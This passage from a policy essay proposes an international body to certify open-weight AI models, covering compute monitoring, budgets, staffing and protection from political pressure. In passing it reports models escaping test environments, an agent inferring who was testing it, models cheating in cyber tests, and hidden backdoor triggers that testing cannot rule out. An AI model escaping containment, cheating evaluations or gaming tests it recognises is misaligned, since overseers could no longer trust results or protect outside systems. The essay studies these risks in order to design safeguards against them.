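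Rost also points out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that one is absent. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The IAEA says it can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material unless Iran implements the Additional Protocol. But a secret enrichment program needs buildings, equipment and uranium, all of which can leave traces, while a hidden trigger in a model may leave none that a tester can find.

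### What an "IAEA for AI" could measure

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would monitor computing power instead of behavior. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this evidence is physical. Training the largest models takes huge data centers that are hard to hide, and the chips are easy to count. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips have only one to three companies, while export-controlled nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) also describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify.

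*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the data center cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise the work. Meters built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as the IAEA's seals do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

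Perfect meters could measure how much computing power a developer used, but not whether the resulting model gives safe advice. A small medical model trained on bad data could endanger patients without reaching the threshold for monitoring.

Computing records could still help a certifier find out whether a developer had told it everything. If a developer declared one large training run and the records showed three, the certifier could ask about the other two. The IAEA lacked this kind of check in Iraq before 1991.

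*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy often object that AI is a general technology with many private developers, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that such differences can be instructive because they show which nuclear methods won't work for AI. Material accountancy, for example, won't work for certifying a model's behavior. Checking whether a declaration is complete is more useful, but it depends on evidence that only the developer has.

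### Evidence that the weights do not contain

| Evidence | What it could show | What a certifier can learn without the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Malicious documents, or test questions that the model has already seen | Sometimes that the model memorized a text, but not that the developer left one out |
| Discarded versions | Whether the developer kept making versions until one passed its tests | Almost nothing |
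| Internal test results | Faults that the developer found but did not publish | Nothing, unless the certifier finds the same faults |
| Changes to a hosted service | New weights, filters or hidden instructions | Often that something changed, but not what or why |

Discarded versions affect how much a good result means, even though nobody will use them. In the invented figures at the start, an unsound model had a 20% chance of passing. Suppose a developer makes five unsound versions, runs similar tests on each, and releases one that passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A certifier can reduce this effect by using private questions unlike the developer's, but it can't measure it without knowing how many versions there were.

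A developer's internal test results could save a certifier a lot of work. If the developer already knows that its model gives bad dosing advice in Swahili, the certifier can start there instead of testing for hundreds of possible faults. Developers have an incentive to hide such results, so a certifier should treat a fault that the developer disclosed and corrected more leniently than one the certifier discovers.

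For hosted services, the main danger is a gap in the record. In June 2022, Iran had the IAEA remove monitoring equipment installed under a 2015 agreement. The agency says it will never be able to restore the knowledge it lost about Iran's production of centrifuges (IAEA, 2025). Similarly, if a host changes a model for a month and then changes it back, a later test can't show what patients or clinicians received during that month. The host would need to keep a change log that it could not secretly rewrite, for example by publishing a hash of each day's entries.

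### The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

Some outsiders began to see this kind of evidence at two American companies in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

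In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, and two organizations that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

These arrangements can give evaluators much more evidence than a downloaded file can. An evaluator inside a company may be able to ask why the company abandoned a training run, or compare its public account of a test with the original results. METR's presence in both companies could also help, because it would have a better idea of what each could reasonably disclose.

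The comparison with bank examiners overstates these evaluators' power, though. Regulators can legally examine a bank without its consent, while these evaluators depend on voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI's terms seem the weaker of the two, since "confidential information" could cover a lot and a delay can matter as much as a deletion when developers replace their models so quickly.

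A certifier could ask for stricter terms. It could mark every redaction in its reports, describe the kind of information removed, and state whether the evaluators would have reached the same conclusion without the missing passage. The terms could also limit any delay to a fixed period, such as 30 days, except for faults that would be dangerous to reveal before the developer fixed them.

Neither agreement would help much with the models that ministries are most likely to download, since the most capable open models are Chinese. A non-aligned body would have to persuade companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek to admit its staff. Its incentives would be weaker than the penalties a bank regulator can threaten, but it could give a broader certificate to developers that open their records, and ministries could favor models with that certificate when they buy hosting and support.

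Many developers would probably still refuse to provide records. In January 2026, the IAEA told Iran that without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted its declared material, which is different from saying that Iran had diverted it. A certifier could likewise certify the behavior it had tested from the weights, list the records it had asked for, and write "unable to conclude" beside any claim that depended on them.

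## The staff, computing power and money required

Under the assumptions below, a body that certified 20 open models a year would need between $15 million and $92 million annually. Staff would be the largest cost. Computing would cost much less, but the body would still have to obtain enough chips to hold the biggest models.

### Holding a large model in memory

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters should take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, but the released files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents out computing power. One reason for the difference is that the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors for small groups of weights.

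All of this has to fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. A server with eight of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips has 1.13 terabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 needs at least two servers, the number vLLM recommends for this chip. Newer chips have more memory, and AMD says one server with eight of its 288-gigabyte chips is enough.

Kimi K3 needs less computation per answer than its size suggests. It uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or groups of weights, for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Featherless AI, which hosts open models, puts this at 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total. But the tester has to load all the parameters, and the chips work efficiently only when many of them share many requests. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*.

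A certifier that rented 64 chips at an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour would spend $2.2 million a year. It would need about 3 million answers to show that a model fails no more than once in 100,000 requests in each of ten languages. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, so this estimate assumes 2,000 tokens per answer. If the 64 chips together produce 20,000 tokens a second, the test would take three and a half days and cost about $21,000.

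Writing the questions would cost far more than the computing. If an expert can write or translate a question and have a colleague check it for $20, 3 million questions would cost $60 million. People would also have to read the answers that the automated grader flagged. If it flagged 2%, they would read 60,000 for each model. At three minutes an answer and $40 an hour, that would cost $120,000, nearly six times as much as the computing.

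### Building and running agent tests

Tests of agents have a similar imbalance. UK AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that this OpenAI model broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. At that median cost, a dozen attempts would total about $2,000. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

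The institute and a security company, SpecterOps, spent five months designing, building and securing the network. If five specialists worked on it full time, at $350,000 each per year including overhead, their labor would have cost about $730,000, more than 300 times what the 12 attempts cost.

A tester can spread that cost over many models, but only while the test remains hard enough. IFP, an American think tank that wants more money for CAISI, estimates that tests of this general kind can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for hacking tests. The head of UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time the institute tested them. The estimate may be more realistic for questions about malaria drugs, which experts can revise when treatment guidelines change.

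A certifier of open models could save money by adopting tests that have become too easy for the best closed models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Open models trail closed ones by some months, so the network could still help distinguish between open models for a while.

Cutting the number or length of attempts is a riskier way to save. UK AISI has found that agents can do more with more computing power, and it warned in July that low-budget tests may understate a model's abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). UK AISI allowed each model ten attempts at its older 32-step network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

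The institute also publishes a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. A certifier could use it, but should fix the stopping rule in advance so that a tester can't stop when the score happens to be above the pass mark. People would still need to read many of the records, because UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

### The people a certifier would need

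The following table gives a possible staff for a small and a large certifier. The numbers are judgments, not figures from an existing body.

| Work | Small certifier | Large certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test design and statistics | 5 | 12 |
| Languages and medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity and agents | 5 | 20 |
| Biology and chemistry | 2 | 10 |
| Interpretability and further training of models | 3 | 13 |
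| Engineering and secure operations | 7 | 20 |
| Management, law, appeals and publishing | 7 | 20 |
| **Total** | **35** | **110** |

The large certifier would be about the size of UK AISI. The British science ministry reports that the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). The institute dates from November 2023, so it has tested about a dozen models a year. It also does a lot of research that a certifier could skip, but testing 20 models a year would still be a demanding target.

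Hiring would be difficult. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Patriotism probably helps UK AISI recruit, but a multilateral body in Geneva or Nairobi would have to appeal to something else.

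American testers have had less money and more turnover. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical post, CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for only 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. By November the center had been renamed CAISSI and still had no permanent leader.

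Other governments' teams are not direct substitutes. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office has a law to enforce. Singapore based its safety institute at a university research center, and India chose a network of universities and other partners. In the joint agent tests, Kenya mainly wrote tasks and annotated answers. Brazil's initial $7 million for AI trust and safety would pay for a team, but not for a large certifier.

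A certifier could hire people whom London and Washington lack, such as Telugu-speaking pharmacists in Hyderabad and Kiswahili-speaking nurses in Nairobi, and pay them well without matching San Francisco salaries. It would have more trouble finding specialists in hacking or interpretability, who can work for an AI company from almost anywhere. Short postings from universities and government laboratories would help, though specialists who leave after a year take much of what they have learned with them.

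### What existing bodies spend

| Body or proposal | Annual budget | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| CAISI, as requested | $28 million | Fiscal 2027 |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million | 2026 estimate |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | 2026 estimate |
| UK AISI | £60 million (about $80 million) | 2026/27 plan |
| WHO prequalification | $30–40 million | About 2023 |
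| IAEA nuclear safeguards | Roughly €160 million (about $170 million) | 2024 |

FedScoop reported the CAISI figure in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and said the center had received the same amount in the two previous years. The figure is far below the $82 million that Dias gives for 2025, though that may have been a request. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The $28 million request appears in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill to give the center $20 million a year, thinks it needs close to $100 million.

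The British plan comes from DSIT (2025). In October 2026 the government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These figures understate the institute's resources, because it also gets priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. A new international body would have to pay for its computing or persuade a member to lend it some.

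### Two budgets for 20 models a year

The budgets below use the staff numbers and $4 chip price given above. Each staff member costs $200,000 at the small certifier and $350,000, IFP's figure, at the large one. If overhead is as high as IFP assumes, $200,000 would allow an average salary of about $110,000. The sums for outside experts, facilities and repeat tests are rough allowances.

| Item | Small certifier | Large certifier |
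|---|---|---|
| Staff | $7.0M (35 people) | $38.5M (110 people) |
| Computing | $2.2M (64 chips) | $9.0M (256 chips) |
| Questions, at $20 each | $0.6M (3,000 in each of 10 languages) | $4.0M (10,000 in each of 20 languages) |
| People checking answers, at $2 each | $0.2M (400 per model and language) | $2.6M (3,200 per model and language) |
| Outside experts and test networks | $1.0M | $6.0M |
| Altered copies of the five most capable models | $0.5M ($100,000 each) | $10.0M ($2 million each) |
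| Secure facilities | $0.5M | $5.0M |
| Repeat tests by a second laboratory | $1.0M | $5.0M |
| Contingency of 15% | $2.0M | $12.0M |
| **Total** | **About $15M** | **About $92M** |
| **Per model** | **About $0.75M** | **About $4.6M** |

The extra money would let the large certifier make stronger claims. If the small certifier's grader flagged 2% of the 3,000 answers in each language, people could read all 60 flagged answers and 340 of the others. If they found nothing dangerous, the certifier could say with 95% confidence that the model failed on less than 1% of such questions. The large certifier's readers would check 3,000 unflagged answers in each language, which would lower that limit to 0.1% if they also found nothing dangerous.

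The difference is greater for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's worst-case test assumed an adversary with millions of dollars' worth of computing power. The small certifier could spend only $100,000 on altering each model, so it would learn little about what a well-funded group could do. It should state this limit on the certificate or leave the test to a member with more money.

Staff costs affect the totals most. Doubling the number of people would add $8 million to the small certifier's budget, while doubling the cost of chips would add about $2.5 million, including the contingency. AI agents might reduce the number of engineers the certifier needs, since they can already write much of the code for running tests, but they can't replace the pharmacists who check whether the grader is right.

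Fees wouldn't cover these costs. If all 20 developers paid $232,750, the WHO's highest fee for a vaccine application, the certifier would collect $4.7 million, less than a third of the smaller budget. If 30 member countries split the rest equally, each would pay about $340,000 for the small certifier or $2.9 million for the large one, and the larger amount is more than India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety.

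### Foreign chips, graders and secrets

Even a certifier with enough money would depend on the two countries whose models it was judging. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, designed all the chips that vLLM lists as verified for Kimi K3, and the US government controls exports of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department, which administers those controls, also issued the order that led Anthropic to cut off its foreign users in June.

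The certifier could buy its chips instead of renting them, and keep them in two or three member countries. A new export rule wouldn't stop those machines from working, although it could prevent repairs and replacements. Europe's largest public supercomputers also use American chips, so a certifier that borrowed time on them would still depend on American supply. Chinese chips are an alternative, but then China could restrict the supply. A certifier that used both American and Chinese chips would have to check that they gave the same results, since differences in software alone can change a model's score by several points.

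The best models for automated grading are often American or Chinese. A grader might favor answers that resemble its own or share the tested model's political blind spots. If the grader were a closed model, its developer could also see the private test questions, change the grader during a test or withdraw it.

A certifier could avoid the last three risks by running open-weight graders on its own machines. To reduce favoritism, it could use one American grader, one Chinese grader and one from elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, and have people decide when the graders disagree. But graders can all make the same mistake. In the joint agent tests, both graders did badly in Telugu and Kiswahili, so their agreement in those languages would be weak evidence that they were right.

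Classified knowledge is harder to replace. A tester may need it to judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work. IFP expects CAISI to develop its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. UK AISI draws staff from British intelligence and shares some of its results only with certain agencies and companies. Neither government would give such material to a body with 30 member countries, and a responsible body wouldn't want to distribute it to its members.

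The certifier has a few options:

- It could write tests from published science. These would catch a model that gives dangerous help with known methods, but might miss errors or insights that only a weapons specialist would recognize.
- It could ask a national laboratory to run a secret test and report only the result. The certificate would name the laboratory and state that the certifier had not checked its work.
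- It could leave nuclear weapons out, and say so in the certificate's scope.

The second option brings back the problem of trust, because an American laboratory could exaggerate the danger of a Chinese model. A finding would be much more persuasive if American and Chinese laboratories each ran their own secret tests and reached the same conclusion, but either might refuse to take part.

### Secure test facilities

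In 2026 several AI models got out of their test environments and acted on other organizations' real systems. A certifier that tested agents would therefore need to protect outsiders from the models, and its test questions and altered model weights from theft.

Machines used for dangerous tests should have no route to the internet. If an agent needs websites or email, the certifier can build imitations inside the closed network. Staff should keep the test network separate from their own work network, give agents passwords that expire quickly, and store records where the agents can't change them. Someone with the authority to stop a test should be on duty throughout. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasts 42.6 hours, so supervising it would take more than five eight-hour shifts.

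Closed networks can still leak information to the model. In April UK AISI reported that an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform worked out which organization was testing it and who one of the operators was, despite the institute's initial precautions. An agent that knows this may also realize it is being tested. Good engineers also make mistakes, and a setup error in Zero Energy gave the models extra access at the start. The certifier should have outsiders try to break out of its facilities before it puts a capable model in them.

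Most tests wouldn't need such precautions. A university in Kigali could run ordinary medical questions on a normal secure server, while one or two guarded sites ran the tests involving hacking, biology and altered copies of models. This would be cheaper than building a guarded site in every member country. But the governments hosting the guarded sites would gain some power over them, which is a reason to have two.

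### Keeping up with new releases

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.7 Code on June 12, 2026, and Kimi K3 on July 27, 45 days later. A full assessment could easily take 12 weeks. The certifier might need two weeks to set up the model and run the automated tests, four for people to check answers and run agents, four for the altered copy and the second laboratory, and two for the developer to reply. A certificate for K2.7 Code would then have appeared in early September, more than five weeks after K3.

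If a model stays its developer's newest for L weeks and certification takes T weeks, the model will have a certificate for

(L − T) / L

of that time. With L = 26 and T = 12, the share is 54%. If the developer replaces its model every 12 weeks, the share is zero.

Governments have sometimes worked much faster. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. It posted its joint assessment with CAISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after the model's launch and four days before the weights were available. But both assessments were about hacking, the institutes already had their tests ready, and neither assessment required nurses in ten countries to check answers.

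A new certifier would start slowly. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of Britain's House of Lords, warned during a reorganization of the government's science ministry that such changes take 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. Creating an international body would probably take longer, but it could start writing test questions and training graders in members' universities while governments negotiated over its headquarters.

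Once running, the certifier could publish provisional results after two weeks and the certificate after twelve. If a model stayed current for 26 weeks, buyers would have some independent evidence for 92% of that time. But a ministry might treat a provisional result as a pass, and later tests might find a serious fault, much as WHO's inspectors did after WHO had listed Covaxin.

Ministries also don't replace their models every time a developer releases a new one. A hospital that has tested a model locally, connected it to its records and trained its staff may keep it for years. The certifier's 20 models should therefore include some that many clinics already use, even if newer ones are available.

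## Independence from governments and developers

Governments have put pressure on international bodies by withholding dues, removing leaders, lending staff, hosting offices and controlling reports. Developers have an easier way to exert pressure when they choose and pay the people who test their products.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. In May 2000, its member states renewed his four-year term by acclamation, a year before it ended. On March 21, 2002, the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, asked the executive council to call for his resignation. The motion needed the support of two-thirds of all council members but failed, with 17 votes in favor, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of all member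 states, which dismissed Bustani on April 22 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The American charges against Bustani included poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale, according to the Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. The OPCW added that some members had supported his renewal only because there was no other candidate. Bustani alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also said that Washington wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have allowed inspections there and weakened the case for war. American officials denied this.

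In July 2003 the tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies, found the dismissal unlawful because the OPCW had given only vague reasons and no hearing before an impartial body. It did not rule on the motive. It awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005 and €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had replaced him within about two months of dismissing him.

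The council's voting rule protected Bustani, but the full membership's rule allowed his dismissal even though fewer than half of the states at the special session voted for it. Abstaining is an easy way for a government to avoid offending a great power, so a certifier should require the votes of two-thirds of all its members to remove its head, with abstentions counting as votes against removal.

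Governments can also pressure a head who wants another term. After Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, contradicted the United States over Iraq, the US government opposed giving him a third term. It argued, reasonably, that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two terms, but dropped its opposition in June 2005. A single fixed term would have prevented the dispute.

### WHO without American money

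President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had supplied roughly a sixth of WHO's funding. According to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), other countries then reduced their contributions too, and WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It merged 76 headquarters departments into 34 and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. A certifier with 35 staff that lost the same share would lose about nine people, more than its whole team for languages and medicine.

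The American government says WHO deserved this. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said WHO had ignored Taiwan's warning at the end of 2019 about a new pneumonia in Wuhan. WHO has replied that Taiwan asked for information in its message and did not mention that the disease could spread between people. WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called 2025 the hardest year in its history. He has since denied that WHO is in crisis and said there would be no new round of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

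China now pays more in mandatory dues than any other WHO member, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised another $500 million over five years, but 林 reports in the Taiwanese site Newtalk that 17 months later there was no record of any specific payment. China has also nominated Song Li, one of its health officials, to succeed Tedros as WHO director-general. Any member may nominate a candidate, but this example shows how one great power can gain influence when the other leaves.

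### The anti-doping agency between Washington and Beijing

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules on drugs in sport and can appeal national decisions. In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a meet in China. The Chinese anti-doping agency found traces of the drug in the swimmers' hotel kitchen, blamed contaminated food and cleared them all. WADA did not appeal, and some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned about the positive tests only in April 2024, from the New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD.

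The head of the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) accused WADA and China of a cover-up. WADA replied that the amounts of the drug were tiny and that it had no evidence to disprove contamination. China denied any wrongdoing. WADA then asked Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. Cottier found no sign that it had favored China and judged its decision not to appeal reasonable. Critics objected that WADA had chosen its own reviewer. That doesn't make his findings wrong, but a certifier would do better to have a review panel in place before any scandal, with members its management did not pick.

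The review did not satisfy the US government, which has withheld its WADA dues for three years:

| Year | Withheld dues | President when the year's dues fell due |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3,624,983 | Biden |
| 2025 | $3,842,482 | Trump |
| 2026 | $3,957,756 | Trump |
| **Total** | **$11,425,221** | |

These figures come from Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026), which adds that the United States objects to WADA's earlier handling of Russian doping. The 2026 dues were about 7.6% of that year's budget, but the Olympic Movement matches what governments pay, so the loss could be twice as large. WADA has left posts unfilled, reduced travel and scaled back research. Its own risk committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk, according to Carveth's *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (2026).

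WADA kept pursuing an American athlete while the dues were unpaid. An American tribunal had accepted that the sprinter Erriyon Knighton's positive test came from contaminated oxtail, and USADA did not appeal. WADA and World Athletics appealed and won. In December 2026, WADA announced that a Swiss court had upheld Knighton's four-year ban, according to *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld* (张, 2026), a report for China's state news agency.

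WADA accepted a claim of contamination from China and rejected one from the United States, while USADA did the opposite. The evidence differed between the two cases, so neither agency was necessarily biased, but either could look biased to someone who already distrusted it. *'Zero-tolerance' stance held up as model* (刘, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, presents China as WADA's strong partner and the United States as out of step, which doesn't help WADA look impartial.

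### Loaned staff, host countries and withdrawn reports

The UN team that searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s relied heavily on experts lent and paid by governments. After newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the team to eavesdrop, American officials said their help had served the weapons search. The Security Council replaced the team that December with one whose inspectors were UN employees. A certifier may need to borrow specialists in hacking or biology, but it should pay them itself and keep them away from models made in their own countries.

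A host country can control who enters. In 1988 the United States refused Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa, citing his organization's links to terrorism, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate from New York to Geneva so he could speak. A host may also control the evidence. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials swapped athletes' urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall, according to investigators for the World Anti-Doping Agency. Russia denied running a state doping program.

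From January 2027, the host country's anti-doping agency will not help plan tests or choose which athletes to test at the Olympic Games. *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026) reports that WADA's executive committee approved this rule unanimously despite American opposition. The rule will apply first to the United States, which will host the next Games in Los Angeles in 2028, and then to every later host. A certifier of AI models could likewise bar its host government from choosing which models or faults to test. The same question would arise for WAICO and the Chinese government, since WAICO has its seat in Shanghai.

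Smaller countries can also put pressure on a multilateral body. In May 2020 WHO's European office published a report on Italy's response to COVID-19 and withdrew it within a day. Its lead author, Francesco Zambon, said that a senior WHO official who had once worked at Italy's health ministry had pressed him to change a passage about the age of the country's pandemic plan. The official denied wrongdoing, and WHO said that the report contained errors and that the Italian government had not asked for its removal. Even if WHO was right, it could have left the report online with corrections so that readers could judge the changes. A certification body independent of the United States and China would still have members that want favorable findings on the models their own ministries use.

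### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence from the companies under inspection comes from India. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). That was usually less than the cost of taking and analyzing all the samples, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

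Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. They studied 473 factories for two years and randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
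- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. Many of these were just inside the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a failure or a suspiciously good result. The new rules cut the rate of false passes by 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest people.

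Pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites, where the regulator imposed the harshest penalties. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. Limiting the influence of a few extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, and the share of readings that met the standard did not rise significantly.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one's effect. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes also support each other. A factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor whom the factory could rehire would still gain from being lenient.

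India has since adopted part of this approach nationally. Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) assign auditors at random but leave audit fees to later guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's prevails. This provision might protect the public from a corrupt auditor, but it gives the auditor little independence from the government.

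A certifier of open models could copy the whole package, and repeat tests would be easier than in Gujarat because a model's weights stay the same between tests, while a factory's pollution can change between visits. If a laboratory falsified ten results and a second laboratory had a 20% chance of retesting each one, the probability that none would be retested is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### The French breast implants

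Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with an unauthorized industrial-grade gel from late 2002 until 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that PIP paid, certified PIP's quality system throughout. DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) puts the number of women affected at about 300,000 in 65 countries. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) gives 400,000.

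PIP hid the gel when auditors came for their annual visits. A French appeal court found that TÜV could still have caught the fraud by comparing the amount of gel PIP bought from its authorized supplier with the number of implants it made, because the figures clearly did not match over several years. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) adds that this mismatch should have led to surprise inspections, which would have exposed the deception. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299* (2023) records an appeal court's finding that the mismatch should have been apparent by an audit in November 2004.

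TÜV Rheinland says it was a victim. Its *PIP breast implants* (2023) points out that the company's job was to certify the quality system, that it never tested the implants, and that PIP gave its auditors false records. A French criminal court convicted PIP's founder of defrauding TÜV and others. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. German courts have rejected claims against TÜV in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also sided with it.

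France is the exception, and accounts of its rulings differ. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that a May 2023 ruling by France's highest court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the court overturned all or part of the lower rulings and sent the matter to another court. Later French decisions have held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise inspections, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay over €10 million to 605 women.

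Nobody has shown that TÜV overlooked the fraud to keep PIP's business. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who deceived the regulator, TÜV was itself deceived by the manufacturer. Random assignment and central funding would have helped less against PIP, because another honest auditor who announced each visit could have missed the gel too. A certifier needs the right to test the product and arrive without warning, as well as independence. It can already test an open model's released files without permission, but it should test hosted copies through ordinary customer accounts that the host can't recognize as the certifier's.

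### Rules for an independent certifier

| Source of pressure | Rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | No money from the American or Chinese government, and no more than 10% from any other state | Several allies could leave together |
| The head | One seven-year term; removal only for misconduct that an independent panel has confirmed, and by two-thirds of all members | Members could choose a compliant head at the start |
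| Loaned staff | The certifier pays them and keeps them off models from their own country | They may hope for a job at home afterwards |
| Host country | Guarded test sites in two countries, and no say for either host in what to test | A host could still refuse visas or seize equipment |
| Publication | A date fixed before testing, no veto, and the developer's reply alongside the result | Staff may soften a report to avoid trouble |
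| Choice of laboratory | Random assignment from an accredited list, with a fixed fee from a central fund | Few laboratories may be able to do the hardest tests |
| Laboratory errors | A second laboratory repeats a random 20% of tests | Both may share a blind spot |

With a 10% cap, the certifier would lose $1.5 million of its $15 million annual budget if its largest contributor left, which it could probably absorb. If three contributors of that size left together, it would lose $4.5 million a year. A reserve of $7.5 million, or half a year's spending, would cover that gap for 20 months while the certifier looked for new members.

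The cap would make the certifier harder to fund, because it would need at least ten contributors paying the maximum or many more paying less. For the $92 million certifier, the maximum would be $9.2 million, more than Brazil's initial allocation for AI trust and safety. Poor members could pay very little; WADA asked Benin for only $1,365 in 2026. The cap must also cover loaned equipment. If one member lent the smaller certifier all its chips, worth $2.2 million a year, that member would be supplying about 15% of the certifier's resources.

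Developers should pay their fees into the central fund before testing starts, and the fee should be the same whether the model passes or fails. The certifier should also remove the model's name from answers before people grade them. A grader might still recognize a model from its style, but would have less opportunity to favor a developer.

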